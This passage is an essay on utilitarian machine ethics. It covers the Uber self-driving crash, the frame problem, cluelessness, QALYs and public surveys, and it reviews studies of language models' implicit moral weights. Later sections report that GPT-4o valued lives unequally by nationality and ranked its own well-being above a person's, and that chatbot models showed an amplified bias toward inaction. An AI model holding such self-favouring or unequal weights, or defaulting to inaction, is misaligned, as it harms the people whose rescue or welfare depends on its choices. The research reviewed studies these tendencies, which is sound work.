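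The software planned to steer round her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It now classed the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one that needed harder braking than the system was allowed to use. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the driver a chance to take over. After that, it sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown. It did not brake as hard as it could because the designers had reserved that for collisions the car could still avoid altogether. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

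The car's braking was limited to 7 metres per second squared, and it could build up only so quickly. A rough calculation from these figures gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres, so the car needed just over two seconds' warning. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left barely enough time to stop, and one at 3.9 seconds would have left plenty.

Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently for nothing. The worry was reasonable, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half, for whatever reason. But the delay was a poor solution. If hitting a pedestrian is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary emergency stop, the car should brake whenever the chance that the hazard is real is above about 1%. It should brake even when it cannot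 avoid the collision, since a slower impact is less likely to kill.

In that last second, an expected-utility calculation would probably have done better than Uber's rule. Earlier, it would have made no difference if it had relied on the same predictions. The software predicted that Herzberg would stand still or move along another lane, so the chance of hitting her was zero, and any weight on her life multiplied by zero is zero. The calculation helps only if it includes the machine's less likely predictions. If the software had given even a 10% chance to a person walking into the car's lane, a calculation with the same weights would have made the car slow down four seconds before the crash.

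The crash was also partly a result of switching off a simpler system, the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. It was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active. Assuming the sensors worked perfectly, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

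Uber also ran a simulation, and told the NTSB that its September 2018 software would have recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started to brake more than four seconds before it. Unlike the earlier software, this version kept an object's history when the label changed. The result is the company's own, and its engineers had by then studied the crash for months. It shows that they fixed the fault, but is little evidence of how the software would handle a hazard nobody has thought of.

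The safety driver was supposed to catch such errors. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. During the trip, she had looked at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

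### Which effects matter

The designers in Tempe had decided in advance that the machine did not need to consider people who cross in the middle of the road. Somebody has to make decisions like this, because a machine cannot consider everything. Picking out the effects that matter without first examining all of them is a version of what philosophers and AI researchers call the frame problem.

Briggs (2012) points out in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that even a perfect ethical reasoner will act badly if it receives the wrong inputs. He imagines a robot whose only moral rule is not to knock down a tower of drink cans unless the tower belongs to its operator. Told to knock down somebody else's red tower, the robot refuses. Told to turn towards the red tower and go straight ahead, it drives into it, because no one has taught it that driving into a tower knocks it over.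 The programmer adds that fact, but the red tower may also be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower may fall onto it. The more the robot can do, the more facts like these it needs.

If the programmer did manage to write them all down, the robot would have too much to think about. Briggs recalls the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story about three robots. The first fails because it overlooks an obvious implication of its own action. The second works through the implications and gets lost in irrelevant ones. The third is told to ignore whatever is irrelevant, and it fails because it is so busy listing things to ignore.

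The rescue drone could end up like any of them. Its rotors may fan a fire, which matters a great deal, but they will also frighten some pigeons and slightly warm the air. A person ignores the pigeons without thinking about them, but a machine that has to prove they are irrelevant spends time doing so. This work comes before the calculations whose computational demands Stenseke analysed. He chose the eight variables in his trolley network himself, and the calculation would have been hopeless with eight thousand.

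Today's systems mostly learn from examples what to pay attention to, so nobody has to write the facts down by hand. This improves on Dennett's robots, but it works best for effects that appear often in the examples. In an emergency, the effect that matters may have appeared in them rarely or never.

People can also lie to the machine. In Briggs's story, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is broken and the red tower is actually green, so the robot knocks it down. An improved robot trusts its own sensors, so the operator says that the owner has given him the tower. A third version stops believing anyone who has given it a forbidden order, which makes it useless to honest people who mixed up two towers. A utilitarian rescue drone would give people an unusually strong reason to lie, because it would go where it could save the most lives. For example, a desperate man with one trapped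 daughter will report ten trapped children.

### Choosing without known probabilities

So far the drone has had a figure for each group, though a doubtful one. Suppose smoke now hides the five, and the drone can establish only that their chance is between 20% and 60%. The two still have a 90% chance each. Three simple rules give three different results.

| Rule | What the drone works out | What it does | Who gets no help |
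|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected utility, using the middle of the range | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 against 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | flies to the five | the two |
| Avoid the worst case | 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 against 1.8 | flies to the two | the five |
| Refuse to act if a probability is unknown | one probability is missing | stays where it is | all seven |

Once someone has listed the outcomes, each rule takes only a few steps to apply, so computing time is no reason to prefer one over another. The choice is partly moral, and the people it affects most will never hear about it.

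Expected utility requires a single number. The evidence did not supply one, so the drone guessed by taking the middle of the range. Many people dislike betting on such guesses. In the Ellsberg paradox, which Roff cites as evidence that human choices are an unreliable guide for machines, people tend to prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. They do so even when they may choose the winning colour, so no single estimate of the unknown odds can explain their preference.

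Avoiding the worst case fits that feeling but can be absurdly cautious. If the chance of saving the five ranged from 35% to 95%, the worst case would be 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, just below 1.8. The drone would fly to the two, although almost every figure in the range favoured the five. The result also depends on what "worst case" means. If it means the worst possible outcome rather than the least favourable probability, the two flights are tied, because either might save nobody.

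Refusing to act is a sensible precaution when doing nothing is safe, as with a weapon that cannot tell whether its target is a soldier. For the drone, staying put saves nobody, and either flight is better at every probability in the range. Passing the decision to a human helps only if the human is ready to make it. Uber's one-second delay was a brief refusal to act, and it left the decision to a driver who had just looked up.

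Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, considers more careful rules for someone whose evidence supports a range of probabilities. A liberal rule permits any act unless some other act is better on every estimate in the range. It lets the drone fly to either group but not stay where it is. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no other act is better on any estimate, which forbids all three options. Under a third rule, an act is clearly permitted or clearly forbidden only when all the estimates agree, and otherwise its status is indeterminate. Greaves finds this the most promising description of how it feels to be at a loss. It is less helpful to an engineer, because the drone has to fly somewhere. The liberal rule is the most usable of the three, but it leaves the machine to pick between the two groups arbitrarily.

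### The far future

Whatever rule it uses, the drone has counted only people who might survive today, but utilitarianism requires counting everyone an act ever affects. A doctor who saved a pregnant woman many centuries ago might have saved an ancestor of Hitler, with no way of knowing it.

Ordinary acts have such effects too. Greaves describes someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, and then the people they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough for a different sperm to reach the egg. A different child is born, who lives a different life and changes the timing of other conceptions. In time, most of the people alive will be ones who would not otherwise have existed.

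The philosopher James Lenman turned this into an objection to consequentialism in 2000. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can tell what long-term effects an action will have.
2. If consequentialism is true, those long-term effects determine what we ought to do.
3. An adequate ethical theory must be able to guide action, so it cannot rest on reasons that we have no way of knowing.

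A course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare argues against consequentialism using the example of the Holocaust. The Holocaust changed who would be born ever after, so a consequentialist can hardly know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. Since he obviously did, the handout concludes that consequentialism must be false.

The unknown effects of a rescue do not actually cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which each step goes up or down by the same amount with equal probability. Some of the steps cancel, but the typical distance from zero still grows with the square root of the number of steps, from about 8 after a hundred steps to about 80 after ten thousand. The unforeseen effects will therefore almost certainly outweigh the lives saved today, for better or worse.

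However, these distant effects can cancel exactly in expectation. For every story in which saving the five leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which not saving them does. If the machine gives both stories the same probability, they don't change the difference between its options, and it is still right to compare 1.8 with 1.5.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can easily give inconsistent probabilities. If somebody is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, "red or not red" gives red a probability of a half, while a list of ten colours gives it a tenth. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Nobody doubts that an unexamined coin should be given even odds, and the statistics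 behind medical trials commonly start from a similar assumption. She thinks pairs of exactly mirrored stories about dictators are as good a case for even odds as the coin. This seems right, although Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, denies that the problem is so easily solved.

Greaves calls these easy cases simple cluelessness. She distinguishes them from complex cluelessness, in which there are real reasons to think that one act would have systematically better long-run effects, real reasons to think the other would, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, perhaps for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so no sensible principle requires a person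 to treat them as exactly balanced.

Chappell thinks a utilitarian can carry on even here. The visible value of saving a child is one life saved, and anyone who wants to revise that figure has to offer a better one. Unknown effects, however vast, do not make a life worth less, so it does not matter that one life is small in comparison. He also rejects the third step of Lenman's argument. If the fate of the world depended on whether you pulled a lever left or right, and you had no way to find out which, you would be unlucky, but the fate of the world would still matter.

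This is a good defence of utilitarianism as a standard of rightness, but it offers a much more modest decision procedure for a machine. The machine adds up the effects it can foresee, and we hope that the rest do not matter.

### Are machines worse off than people?

A human rescuer can't predict the next century any better than the drone can. The problem also isn't limited to utilitarianism, since Greaves observes that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences. But when the consequences are unclear, a machine that only adds them up has no other basis for choosing, while a paramedic who also believes in keeping promises and treating the nearest patient first can still act on those principles.

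Scale makes a bigger difference. When one paramedic decides to treat the old before the young, the distant effects are as random as those of helping someone across the road. A manufacturer that builds the same preference into a hundred thousand machines is setting a policy, and people may adapt to it. If cars always stop for anyone who steps into the road, pedestrians will learn to step out, and cities may change in ways that are good or bad for safety. If rescue drones reliably favour large groups, people may choose to shelter in crowds. These effects are systematic but hard to evaluate, so the machine's designers face complex cluelessness, while the individual rescuer faces only the simple kind.

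The designers also have more time than the car does. Chappell says that long-run effects deserve more study from a grant-maker with billions of dollars to spend than from somebody who gives a few hundred. A carmaker is in much the same position. It can spend months studying how pedestrians respond to its cars and change the policy if they respond badly. The car itself, with 1.2 seconds left, should not try to calculate long-run effects such as those on urban planning.

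### How far ahead to look

All of this suggests giving the machine a short time horizon, a point after which it stops counting consequences. Winfield's robot looked ten seconds ahead. Mason reports that the philosophers J. J. C. Smart and Shelly Kagan both responded to the problem of unknowable consequences by proposing that we consider near effects and ignore distant ones. Mason finds it odd that events centuries away should define what is right. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, also lists an appeal to short-term consequences among the possible ways to rescue consequentialism.

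A machine can leave the distant effects of its choice out of the calculation when it cannot tell which way they will go. If it has no more reason to expect a future dictator from one flight than from the other, those effects add zero to the expected difference between the two. Smart gave a weaker reason for leaving them out, which was that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves is surely right that they do not, since a few seconds' delay can change who is born.

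That argument covers only effects the machine cannot predict. People who survive hours under rubble can die days later, when toxins from crushed muscle damage their kidneys. A drone with a one-hour horizon would count them as saved. If such deaths would cut the two people's chance of survival from 90% to 45% but leave the five's unchanged, the expected number of lasting survivors would be 0.9 for the two and 1.5 for the five, and the drone should have gone to the five. A fixed time limit is therefore a bad cutoff. Before the drone takes off, the designers should include in its estimates any later effect that they have real evidence about, such as kidney failure.

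## Where do the weights on lives and suffering come from?

Suppose the drone's predictions are as good as anyone could make them. After accounting for kidney failure and every other foreseeable complication, each of the five really has a 30% chance and each of the two a 90% chance. The drone still can't choose until someone specifies what it should count.

Suppose the five are again children with about 70 years left to live, but the two are adults with about 25 years left. Without help, the children will die instantly and the adults will die slowly and in pain.

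| What the machine counts | Flying to the five | Flying to the two | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | the two |
| Years of life saved | 1.5 × 70 = 105 | 1.8 × 25 = 45 | the five |
| Slow deaths prevented | 0 | 1.8 | the two |

The last row would be the same with five hundred children, because an instant death involves no suffering to prevent. A compromise between the first two rows nearly always favours the children. If the machine adds a fixed bonus to each survivor's remaining years, the drone flies to the two only when that bonus exceeds 200 years.

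Sensor data can't determine which row the drone should use. People have looked for the weights on lives and suffering in philosophical argument, market prices and opinion surveys. Language models also have something like these weights, though nobody deliberately gave them any.

### Comparing one person's pain with another's

A machine that counts suffering needs a common unit for it. Suppose the drone carries one dose of painkiller for two trapped people, who each rate their pain from 0 to 10. The dose would take the man from 8 to 3 and the woman from 6 to 2. He gains five points and she gains four, so he should get it. But if she has lived through worse pain than he has and reserves the top of her scale for it, each of her points may equal one and a half of his. Her gain would then be worth six of his points. Asking them again won't help, since both are already using the scale honestly.

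People's choices don't reveal these weights either. In the standard theory of choice under risk, a person's choices reveal her utilities only up to an arbitrary zero and unit. Someone who maximises the expected value of *u* also maximises that of 10*u* + 3, so her choices can't show which scale to use. The scale matters once a machine adds her utilities to someone else's, because multiplying hers by ten gives her ten times the influence. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could justify comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, and that economists who did so were making a value judgement.

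Another economist, John Harsanyi, replied in 1955 that people make such comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in the other person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing. Differences in how people feel have causes, such as biology and experience. If two people are alike in all of these and react the same way to an injury, Harsanyi thought it arbitrary to suppose that one suffers ten times as much as the other.

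He also gave a reason for adding the numbers up. If you had to choose what the drone should do, knowing only that you were equally likely to be any of the seven people, your chance of surviving would be 1.5/7, or 21%, if it flew to the five, and 1.8/7, or 26%, if it flew to the two. Someone maximising expected utility from this position would choose the act with the highest average utility, which for a fixed group of people is also the act with the highest total.

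The exercise is impartial, but it doesn't determine what to value. If you care about years of life instead of bare survival, you would send the drone to the children, because you can expect 15 years if it flies to them and 6.4 if it flies to the adults. Similarly, Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society both follow expected utility theory, and society never overrides a unanimous preference, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities, but his theorem doesn't determine the weights.

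Harsanyi's argument supports a sensible default for a machine, which is to treat a given injury as equally bad for everyone unless there is evidence otherwise. This default will be wrong about the woman with the unusual pain scale, and it gets weaker as the creatures become less like us. Reducing Suffering's essay on machine ethics questions whether anyone can define pleasure and pain for arbitrary agents, and proposes that machines satisfy preferences instead. It assigns humans stronger preferences than mice, and mice stronger ones than bacteria, but it doesn't give figures, which a machine would need to decide how many mice outweigh a person.

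### Living every life

*Computational Morality (Part 4)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends a more vivid version of Harsanyi's exercise. The judge imagines having to live every affected life in turn, then picks whatever makes the whole series go best. Someone who had to live all seven lives in the drone case would probably send the drone to the children, since that adds 105 expected years to the series.

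The method excludes no pleasure or pain on principle. A sadist's enjoyment of whipping someone counts, but a judge who must also live the victim's life will find that the pain far outweighs it. Inequality needs no separate rule, because the judge also lives the lives of the people who have less. If two options come out equal, the author allows a random choice, a rule that Winfield's dithering robot lacked.

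The author concedes that "the actual maths part" is missing, and expects mathematicians who specialise in game theory to supply it. But a machine needs this part most, and game theory doesn't provide the number of years of contentment that would make up for a year of agony. Even someone who has lived through both must decide what that number is.

The weight given to suffering can change how large a population should grow. The post's author claims that growth should stop at the same size whether or not suffering gets more weight than pleasure, but a commenter objects that this is bad calculus. At the best size when harm and benefit count equally, one more person adds exactly as much harm as benefit. If harm counts five times as much, that person adds five times as much harm as benefit, so growth should have stopped earlier. The commenter is right, except in the special case where the extra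 person adds neither.

Imagining that one person lives all the lives also makes every trade between people look like a sacrifice now for a gain later. Many critics of utilitarianism deny that a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another in this way.

### Would a least-suffering machine kill everyone?

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that public policy should aim at the least avoidable suffering rather than the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart replied in 1958 with a short paper in the journal *Mind*. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at some point, so a ruler who had to minimise suffering would be obliged to use it.

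The objection applies to smaller machines too. Suppose a rescue robot carrying sedatives finds a man trapped and in pain. It could dig him out, which would take hours and lead to months of painful surgery, or give him a fatal overdose. If suffering is all that counts, the overdose is better because it spares him the wait and the surgery.

*Computational Morality (Part 4)* calls this dismissal unfair, arguing that any serious version of the rule accepts suffering that later pleasure outweighs and minimises only the rest. This version could save the trapped man, but it requires the comparison between pleasure and pain that the rule seemed to avoid. Suppose he faces two years of pain followed by 30 good years, and the machine counts a year of pain as *k* times as bad as a good year is good. It should dig him out if 2*k* is less than 30, so it saves him at *k* = 10 but gives him the overdose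 at *k* = 20.

Another solution is to count frustrated preferences as well as pain. Nearly everyone wants to go on living, and Reducing Suffering points out that a machine devoted to satisfying preferences will not do something nobody wants. This works better for the trapped man, provided that his wish to live counts for more than his wish to be out of pain. It helps less with a newborn baby, who has no preference about dying.

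Popper had an easier reply, since he offered the principle alongside others, such as tolerance and resistance to tyranny. A legislator who holds all of these won't conclude that mass killing is good policy, but a machine with only one instruction has no other principle to rule it out. Its designers can't rely on the grief that a killing would cause either, since that would protect only people whom somebody would miss.

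The philosopher Simon Knutsson argues that ordinary utilitarianism faces a parallel problem, because it seems to require killing everyone if happier beings could take their place. That is a fair point against anyone who abandons the least-suffering rule in order to maximize total welfare, but it doesn't make the least-suffering rule safer to install. An engineer who has the machine also count death as a loss must still specify how large a loss it is.

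### Prices and health measures

Governments already use figures to value lives. The best known is the value of a statistical life, which economists mostly derive from how much people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 workers each demand an extra $800 a year to take a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Together they receive an extra $8 million for one extra expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $8 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long used a central estimate of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars.

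Putting a dollar value on a death lets a machine weigh it against other costs. If a death counts as $10 million and an unnecessary emergency stop as $1,000, a self-driving car should brake hard for a hazard that may not exist whenever the chance of a fatal collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. That threshold is a hundredth of the 1% in the Uber example, so the car would brake more readily.

Nobody would accept $8 million for certain death, and the figure is a poor guide to what we owe someone trapped in front of us. It also depends on income, since richer workers can afford to demand more for the same risk. A drone that used each victim's own valuation would go to richer victims first. Agencies avoid this by applying one average figure to everybody, a moral decision that can't be derived from labour-market data.

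Health economists count years instead of lives and adjust them for quality. One year in full health is one quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY. To find the weight for a year in worse health, interviewers may ask people to choose between ten years with some condition and a shorter time in full health. If a person finds seven healthy years just as good, the condition has a weight of 0.7, and ten years with it are worth seven QALYs. Interviewers may instead ask about a hypothetical treatment that either cures the condition or kills the patient. If someone would accept it only when the chance of a cure is at least 70%, the weight is again 0.7.

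So a QALY weight is an average of many people's opinions, often about conditions they have never had. People who live with a disability tend to rate it less badly than people who imagine it, so the weight depends on who is asked. Some weights fall below zero. In the survey behind Britain's original scale for one widely used questionnaire, the worst health state scored –0.594, meaning respondents considered it considerably worse than being dead. A machine that applied this weight directly would count keeping such a patient alive as a harm.

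If one of the two adults already has a condition with a weight of 0.7, rescuing her yields 17.5 QALYs instead of 25. The drone's calculation would then favor saving an able-bodied person first. Disability advocates have objected to this for decades, and in 2010 the US Congress barred Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, from using QALY thresholds to decide what it covers.

Counting plain years avoids that problem but still favours the young. The score that British transplant services use to allocate livers does this within a five-year limit. Favouring the young can also be unpopular. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency published an alternative analysis that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults. The agency dropped the discount after an outcry from critics, who called it a "senior death discount". The argument for it was that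 an older person who avoids death usually gains fewer years. The same argument supports sending the drone to the children, and most people find it much easier to accept in that case.

### Asking the public

If experts can't agree on the weights, perhaps the public should choose them. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports six online surveys of Americans about driverless cars. In one, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, 23% approved.

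Participants did not themselves want to ride in cars programmed to minimise deaths. Asked to imagine that the car would sacrifice them and a family member, they gave a median likelihood of buying it of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. Regulation would not easily solve the problem. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without a law requiring it to minimise deaths and 21 with one. If driverless cars turned out to be safer than human drivers, such a law could lead to more deaths by keeping people in ordinary cars.

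These answers give a designer two different weights for a passenger's life, one from people judging as citizens and one from people choosing a car to buy. A utilitarian would use the first, but would also have to count the deaths that would follow if nobody bought the car.

The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018, was much larger. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car with failed brakes that was bound to hit one of two groups, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. People from 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million decisions. The characters varied in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species, and in whether they were passengers and whether they were crossing legally. The car could stay on course or swerve. Researchers have since compared chatbots' choices with these nine preferences, as in *Large-scale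 moral machine experiment on large language models*.

The team measured each preference by how much more often people spared characters with a given feature, averaged over everything else in the scene. People spared the young 49 percentage points more often than the old, and favored the larger group by about the same margin. They also spared higher-status characters more often than lower-status ones and, among individual characters, dogs more often than criminals.

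Opinion also varied by country. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives scores from the experiment's public website, which rescales each preference so that, among 117 countries, the one with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1.

| Preference for sparing | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
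| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's zero means that Japanese visitors cared less about the numbers than visitors from any other country on the list, not that they ignored them. Even so, a manufacturer that followed local opinion would need to change a car's weights when it crossed a border, and the car would put a pensioner at greater risk in Mexico than in China.

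Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part and were disproportionately young, male and educated, so they did not represent their countries. Better sampling could fix that, but it would not show that the majority is right. Even if most people would rather run over a homeless man than an executive, that is no reason for a car to do so. In 2017, a German government commission had already ruled out such distinctions, including those based on age, in unavoidable accidents. Awad and colleagues, who ran the survey, wanted policymakers to know what the public thinks, not necessarily to follow it.

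The design may also have created some of the preferences it measured, because visitors had to pick one group. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later let people choose to treat both groups equally, and most did so when the groups differed in traits such as sex or social status. Tests of language models have had the same problem.

### Weights that nobody wrote down

A developer can put a language model in charge of a decision without specifying any weights on lives or suffering, but the model will still favour some outcomes over others. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how strongly. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes and asked each model which outcome it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often each outcome was chosen.

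From these frequencies they estimated a utility for every outcome. The method treats each utility as a bell curve, and the chance that a model picks *x* over *y* depends on the gap between the two means relative to their combined standard deviation. If the mean for *x* is higher by one combined standard deviation, the model picks *x* about 84% of the time. The method fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were cyclic, with *x* beating *y*, *y* beating *z* and *z* beating *x*.

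To get exchange rates between lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of people saved, and *a* and *b* are constants for that country. Setting two countries' curves equal gives the number of lives from one that are worth one life from the other. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. A drone with those weights would rescue one person from Japan from the rubble rather than nine Americans. In a separate comparison, the model ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

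The logarithm makes these rates sensitive to differences in *b*. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between their values of *b* gives a rate of ten to one. Halving the gap lowers the rate to about three to one. The wording of the question could matter too, since the model is asked which state of the world it would prefer and isn't told that the people in the other option will die.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether the ranking of countries came from the forced choice. GPT-4o compared every pair of the same 11 countries twice, once on a four-point scale with no middle option and once on a five-point scale with a "no preference" option. On the four-point scale, it again favoured some countries over others. On the five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

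GPT-4o is not unusual in this. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports on 24 models that were asked directly about their preferences and could answer that two options were equal or that it depended. The share of such answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%.

Neither format gives a model's true weights. Mazeika and colleagues noted that a model may deny favouring any country when asked directly, and a trained habit of answering politely would also produce the neutral answers. For a machine that has to act, the behaviour that matters is its choice when the two sides are nearly equal. The slight preferences that appear when it is forced to choose do no damage if "no preference" leads it to pick at random, but if it has to name a group and always names the same one, people from some countries will die more often.

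### The same question in a different setting

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) checked the claim that a model has a single set of weights. Five models compared every pair of 50 outcomes, which included averting deaths in seven world regions, receiving sums of money and saving various animals. They did this in five settings: with no task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason briefly before answering.

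The broad order hardly changed: the average rank correlation between settings was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and human lives were among the things whose order changed most. The exchange rates varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

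Trhlik and colleagues calculated these rates as ratios of utilities, with "no change" as zero, rather than from the logarithmic curves used in the earlier work, so their result does not directly correct the earlier figure of ten American lives. The amount of money that a model treated as worth one life varied by a factor of about 1.9, which is less than the overall median. But the drone's choice between 1.8 and 1.5 reverses if the relative weight of the two groups changes by more than 20%.

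When Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic makes, was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other settings. Of the five models, Claude was the most sensitive to its setting, and the smallest model was the least. Greater capability may therefore make a model's choices more consistent within one setting, as Mazeika and colleagues found, but not across settings.

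### Do language models behave as utilitarians?

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models behave more like expected-utility maximisers in some ways, such as valuing a gamble closer to its expected utility. But one can maximise expected utility for almost any set of values, including selfish ones. Utilitarianism also requires counting everyone equally, which a model does not do if it trades ten American lives for one Japanese life.

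The logarithmic curve would also be a problem even if every country had the same one, because it makes each additional life worth less than the last. If it also holds for gambles, saving ten people for certain is as good as an even chance of saving either one person or a hundred. A utilitarian who counts lives would prefer the gamble, because it saves 50.5 people on average.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how four models and 285 Americans responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. In nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought, the models were more altruistic than the people. The other 13 set costs and benefits against moral rules. In these, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more strongly than the people.

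Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a rule, so the preference doesn't seem to come from respect for rules. It would be especially harmful in a rescue drone, whose job is to act.

Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models, unlike the human participants, tended to answer "no". A model that answers "no" when asked whether the drone should turn back for the five may also answer "no" when asked whether the drone should carry on to the two. Both biases appeared in a second study with reworded dilemmas and in a third with everyday problems from Reddit.

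In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' verdicts were highly sensitive even to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models do not stand. This is also a reason for caution about *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, in which Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 dilemmas and found that both gave utilitarian answers to some and rule-based answers to others. The models may have been responding to morally relevant differences between the dilemmas, to how the questions were put, or to both. Some questions asked for a yes or no, and others for a rating from 1 to 7.

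Some of these tendencies seem to come from the last stage of training. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot was biased toward saying no and toward doing nothing. The version without fine-tuning had neither bias, and neither did one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Developers had trained the chatbot by rewarding answers that people liked, which apparently produced the biases.

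Further training could presumably change the weights again. Mazeika and colleagues modified a model's utilities to match those of a citizens' assembly simulated from US census profiles. This reduced the model's political bias, including on questions outside its training. A developer could use the same method to make a model value all lives equally, but would have to check that it still did so in a news article, a school essay and an emergency call. A written table of weights is much cruder, but it gives the same answer however somebody words the emergency.

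## If the sum is right, is the act right?

Suppose the drone's designers have decided that every life counts as 1 and nothing else counts, and suppose the drone's predictions are correct. It calculates that flying to the two people will save 1.8 lives on average and that flying to the five will save 1.5. The sum is correct, but someone can still deny that the drone ought to go to the two.

### What the arithmetic proves

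The argument for the drone's choice has two premises:

1. Of the acts available, flying to the two saves the most people on average.
2. The right act is whichever one saves the most people on average.

If both premises are true, flying to the two is right. Better sensors and faster chips make the first premise more certain, but not the second. The drone could add up something else just as accurately, such as the survivors' heights. If the five are children about 1.2 metres tall and the two are adults about 1.7 metres tall, flying to the children saves 1.8 metres of combined height on average and flying to the adults saves 3.06. A machine could maximise this total without error, and nobody would think that made its choices right.

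A utilitarian machine's choices may therefore be easier to calculate than those of machines that follow other moral theories, but no more correct. Skill at adding up welfare is no evidence that we ought to maximise it. This gives no reason to leave the decision to a person, since a paramedic who does the same sum in her head relies as much as the drone does on the premise that we ought to maximise welfare.

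In *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, Della Foresta (2020) argues that consequentialism is the most plausible basis for a machine's ethics because a machine can compute it, it gives consistent verdicts, and it always gives an answer. He comes close to treating these features as evidence that the verdicts are right. In his example, a car swerves towards a self-driving car carrying five people. A second self-driving car, carrying one person, drives off the road to make room for the car carrying five. He calls the second car's action obligatory because every alternative harms more people.

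But the height rule is consistent too, and it gives an answer whenever there isn't a tie. Della Foresta could fairly reply that he is choosing a theory to install, and that a theory no machine can apply is useless for that. Computability is a good reason to choose between acceptable theories, but it doesn't make a theory acceptable. Della Foresta also rejects rule-based ethics because it has no way to decide between two rules that conflict. A utilitarian machine avoids such conflicts only because somebody has already settled them by choosing the weights.

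### Adding up different people

The best-known argument against the second premise comes from the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person can sensibly accept a painful operation now to gain healthy years later. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were one person. But the people who lose are not the people who gain, so nothing makes up for their loss. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

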